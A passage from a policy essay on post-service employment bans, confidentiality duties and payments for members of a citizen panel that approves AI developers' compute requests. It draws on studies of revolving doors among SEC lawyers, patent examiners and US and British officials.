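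There is little evidence that past employment alone makes officials lenient. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Across 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case, those who had come from private law firms got about the same results as the others. This is a small sample, and most of these lawyers had presumably given up their old jobs. A programmer on leave from a developer would expect to go back, so the law should exclude current employees and anyone with a right to return. For people who have left, a bar of two or three years is probably enough.

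Owning shares is a more direct problem. If an approval raised a developer's share price by 5%, a former engineer with $400,000 of its shares would gain $20,000. A nurse with $100,000 in a retirement fund with 5% of its money in the same company would gain $250. Excluding everyone with a retirement fund would shrink the lottery pool for almost no benefit. US ethics law allows officials to grant waivers for financial interests too small to be likely to affect someone's integrity. A fixed limit in the law would be safer for keyholders, because whoever grants a waiver is doing the keyholder a favour.

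It makes sense to exclude public employees only if they work for a department that applies for compute, runs the draw or sets the panel's budget. A rule against all public employees would also exclude nurses in public hospitals and teachers in state schools, who have nothing to do with AI clusters.

### What the hope of a job does

A regulator who hopes to work in the industry might go easy on possible employers. But a company looking for someone who understands the rules may be impressed by a tough regulator, which gives the regulator a reason to work harder and build expertise. The effect depends partly on whether the company hires former regulators for their skill or their influence.

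Patent examiners show signs of favouring firms that later hire them. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Within each specialist unit, applications reach examiners more or less at random, so examiners couldn't pick easy ones from firms they liked. Examiners who later moved to a firm had granted it 12.6–17.6% more patents.

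Patent examiners who later left to work for firms were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them. Their grant rates were 6.2–11% higher for other firms in the same postal area as their eventual employer, and the favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. They also granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to work next. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern, which makes it harder to argue that firms merely hired people who already liked their applications.

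The extra patents seem to have been worse. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires an explicit deal.

SEC lawyers look quite different. deHaan and colleagues followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases brought between 1990 and 2007 over misleading accounts. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured the lawyers' toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

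SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a typical firm, the cases of those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of SEC experience had 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. But some outcomes were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or moved to firms with many former SEC staff.

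The SEC lawyers' data begin only after the agency had decided to sue, so deHaan and colleagues couldn't see whether lawyers had dropped cases earlier to please future employers. They also acknowledge that the best lawyers may be both tougher and more employable, although their results held up when they adjusted for signs of ability.

The broader evidence is also mixed. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) traced the careers of senior US regulators and found that those who moved between government and business enforced rules more strictly than those who didn't. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) notes that findings differ from agency to agency.

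A keyholder's work is closer to a patent examiner's than to a trial lawyer's, because keyholders and examiners both approve or refuse requests from possible employers. A keyholder also has less chance to show rigour than a trial lawyer, whose skill is visible in court. This is particularly true if individual votes are secret, because a developer would then learn only that the panel had refused its request.

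If hope of a job with a developer raised every member's risk of a wrong approval by 15%, roughly the effect among patent examiners, the 6-of-9 panel in the earlier model would approve about twice as many dangerous requests. This estimate assumes every member wants such a job, which is unlikely in a group chosen by lot.

### What US and British law restrict

The main US limits on former federal officials restrict whom they may contact. The Federal Trade Commission, a competition and consumer regulator, restates them in its *Rules of Practice* (2026). The Institute for Government's *Jobs after government* sets out the British rules.

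| Who | How long | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| US officials who worked substantially on a specific matter | For life | No representing others to the government on that matter |
| US officials responsible for a matter in their last year | Two years | No representing others to the government on that matter |
| Senior US officials | One year | No contacting their old agency to seek a decision for someone else |
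| British ministers and the top two ranks of civil servants | Two years | No lobbying the government |
| Heads of British departments | Three months | Expected to wait before taking an outside job |

None of the three US limits in the table stops an official from joining a company whose requests they used to decide, or from advising its staff behind the scenes. The FTC says extra federal rules on this are unnecessary, partly because professional rules generally stop lawyers from giving such help on matters they handled in government. Those rules wouldn't cover a nurse or programmer who had served as a keyholder.

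In Britain, ministers must seek advice on any job they want to take within two years of leaving office, and the adviser can recommend a delay or limits on the work. Under the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, officials who need approval for a job should not accept or announce it until they have that approval.

Enforcement has been the weak point. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) could point out a breach but couldn't punish anyone, and its former chair called it "toothless". The committee closed on 13 October 2025, according to the government notice *ACOBA's closure* (2025). The prime minister's independent adviser now handles former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, handles senior officials.

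The rules stayed largely the same after the change of supervisor. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a British watchdog, said the government should explore penalties for breaches, as reported in Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026). On 17 November the Civil Service Commission published a review, requested by ministers, recommending ways to modernise the rules for senior officials.

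### What happens when a ban starts at a certain salary

The US one-year contact ban depends on basic pay, and in 2021 it applied to those earning at least $172,400. Researchers can use this limit to test whether officials care about later jobs. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) examined the records of 22 million federal employees between 2004 and 2021. In 33 agencies, an unusually large number of people earned just under the limit. They estimate that 49% of staff in these agencies responded to the rule, giving up an average of $6,400 in pay to stay below the limit.

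SEC salaries bunched below the limit only after the agency's exemption ended in 2013. SEC lawyers above the limit then increased their enforcement activity. This is better causal evidence than a comparison of people who left with people who stayed, because the rule changed while the lawyers were still in their jobs. The increase may also fit with deHaan and colleagues' finding, if lawyers who hoped for private work were tough in the cases they brought but less eager to bring new ones.

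A 2007 cooling-off law barred congressional staff who earned at least 75% of a member's salary from lobbying their former employers for a year. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found that staff responded by keeping their pay below that level. A compute law can avoid this problem by applying the same ban to every keyholder, whatever their pay.

Longer contact bans may do little by themselves. In the model Kalmenovitz and colleagues fitted to their data, extending the one-year ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of staff by 0.13%, while removing the ban would increase leniency by 1.7%. The effects are small partly because officials can avoid the ban by staying under the salary limit, and because the ban still lets them take a job and give advice. Barring keyholders from working for developers at all could have a larger effect, but these estimates don't cover such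 a rule.

### A nurse, a programmer and a two-year ban

Suppose the law bars former keyholders from working for AI developers and cloud companies for two years. A nurse who returns to a hospital loses no income. A programmer who earned $200,000 a year at one of these companies before serving might have to take a job at a bank for $140,000, losing $120,000 over the two years.

The nurse has less to lose, but an innocent reason for a developer to offer her a job might be harder to find. A developer could have good reasons to want the programmer's technical skill. Unless it needs medical knowledge, it would probably want the nurse for what she knows about the panel, or to reward her for a vote. The programmer could be tempted either to show competence or to return a favour, while the nurse would have much less to gain from looking rigorous.

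The public could pay every departing member $120,000, which would cost $360,000 a year if three left annually. Paying only those who lost income would cost an average of $40,000 a year if one member in nine were in the programmer's position. But the government would have to decide what each person could have earned, and a friendly developer could inflate the claim by making a generous offer it knew the member couldn't accept. Flat payments would give the nurse a windfall, but no official could use them to reward or punish a member.

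A longer ban makes a job promised by a developer less attractive, but it is also harder on honest members. The table assumes that a member discounts future money by 5% a year and believes there is a 20% chance each year that the developer will drop its promise.

| Length of ban | Value left in the promised job | Income the programmer loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 76% | $60,000 |
| 2 years | 58% | $120,000 |
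| 5 years | 26% | $300,000 |
| 10 years | 7% | $600,000 |

If the member trusted the developer completely, a two-year ban would reduce the value of the developer's promise by only 9%, so the ban works mainly by giving the developer time to change its mind.

Short terms make long bans especially unattractive to people who work in technology. A programmer who served one year and then faced a five-year ban would lose $300,000 per year served, compared with $40,000 for a three-year term and a two-year ban. The five-year ban might also damage the programmer's career permanently. If half of what the programmer knew about large AI systems went out of date every two years, less than a fifth would still be useful when the ban ended.

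Short terms also put more people under the ban. If nine members serve one-year terms and face a five-year ban, 45 former members would be restricted at any time, compared with six under three-year terms and a two-year ban.

In September 2026 the FTC abolished a rule that required some former employees to get clearance before working on certain matters, saying the rule had made economists and technologists harder to recruit. The rule had gone beyond the limits for other federal agencies. Tabakovic and Wollmann likewise warn that a cooling-off rule could discourage talented people from becoming patent examiners, or remove a reason for examiners to work hard.

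A citizen panel can do without people who work in technology more easily than an expert agency can. If one adult in twenty worked in technology, about 63% of randomly chosen panels of nine would include no technology workers, even if everyone invited agreed to serve. The panel's researchers are a bigger concern, because AI developers would probably like to hire them. They also need a cooling-off rule, and enough pay to make it tolerable.

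It seems reasonable to ban members for two years from working for companies that made requests during their term, or from doing paid work for those companies through a consultancy. A programmer, for example, could still work for a bank or a hospital. The government should show people the list of companies before they accept a seat and tell them promptly when it grows. Nobody should be able to grant exceptions, because members might try to please whoever had that power.

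### Secrets and payments after the term

A former keyholder may know a developer's trade secrets, the panel's security arrangements and which arguments persuaded particular colleagues. Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup* explains that the British rules are meant partly to prevent people from profiting from what they learned in government. The US contact limits don't cover the confidential information former officials have, so a compute law would need its own secrecy duty.

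The duty of confidentiality should outlast the cooling-off period. A trade secret may stay valuable until the developer publishes it. Details that could help somebody steal the key stay dangerous as long as any chip accepts that key. Colleagues' votes and private remarks could remain secret for the members' lifetimes. But the law must let former members report bribery, threats or misconduct to auditors and courts. It should also void any private agreement that forbids such reports, so that a developer can't use confidentiality to hide its own crime.

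Payments after the term are harder to stop. If the developer promises to pay after the member leaves, the member has to sign first and trust the developer to pay. Unlike a bribe paid in advance, this bargain still works in the last month of a term, and a short term reduces the member's wait for the money.

The developer may have a good reason to keep its promise, because current members can see how it treats former ones. If it promises each helpful member a $500,000 job after they leave, breaking one promise would save it $500,000, but it might then lose the next panel's cooperation. One-year terms produce nine former members a year for current members to observe, compared with three under three-year terms, so rapid turnover could even help the developer build a reputation for paying.

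De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that officials can learn from past behaviour and industry custom that leniency leads to a job, without anyone saying so. Whistleblower protections and close scrutiny of meetings can deter an ordinary bribe, but in these cases there may be no conversation to report. This is a strong reason to ban officials from taking such jobs, so that prosecutors don't have to prove a bargain.

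The ban should also cover consulting and speaking fees, shares, gifts, and payments to relatives meant to reward the member. Former members could report their income and employers to the panel's auditors every year for five years. Auditors would still miss some payments, especially ones made abroad or long after the reporting period.

Paying for the ban in instalments would make it easier to enforce, because it is easier to withhold money than to get it back. The $120,000 could come as eight quarterly payments of $15,000, which would stop if the former member broke the rules. British ministers who leave after less than six months, or after a serious breach of the ministerial code, are expected to give up their severance pay of three months' salary. But the government can't force them to repay it without new legislation.

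Stopping the payments wouldn't deter someone with a million-dollar job offer. A court can impose a civil penalty for breaches of the US contact limits of $50,000 or the amount the person received, whichever is greater, and offenders can also go to prison. A compute law could use the same formula and also punish the company, for example by denying it new training runs for a year.
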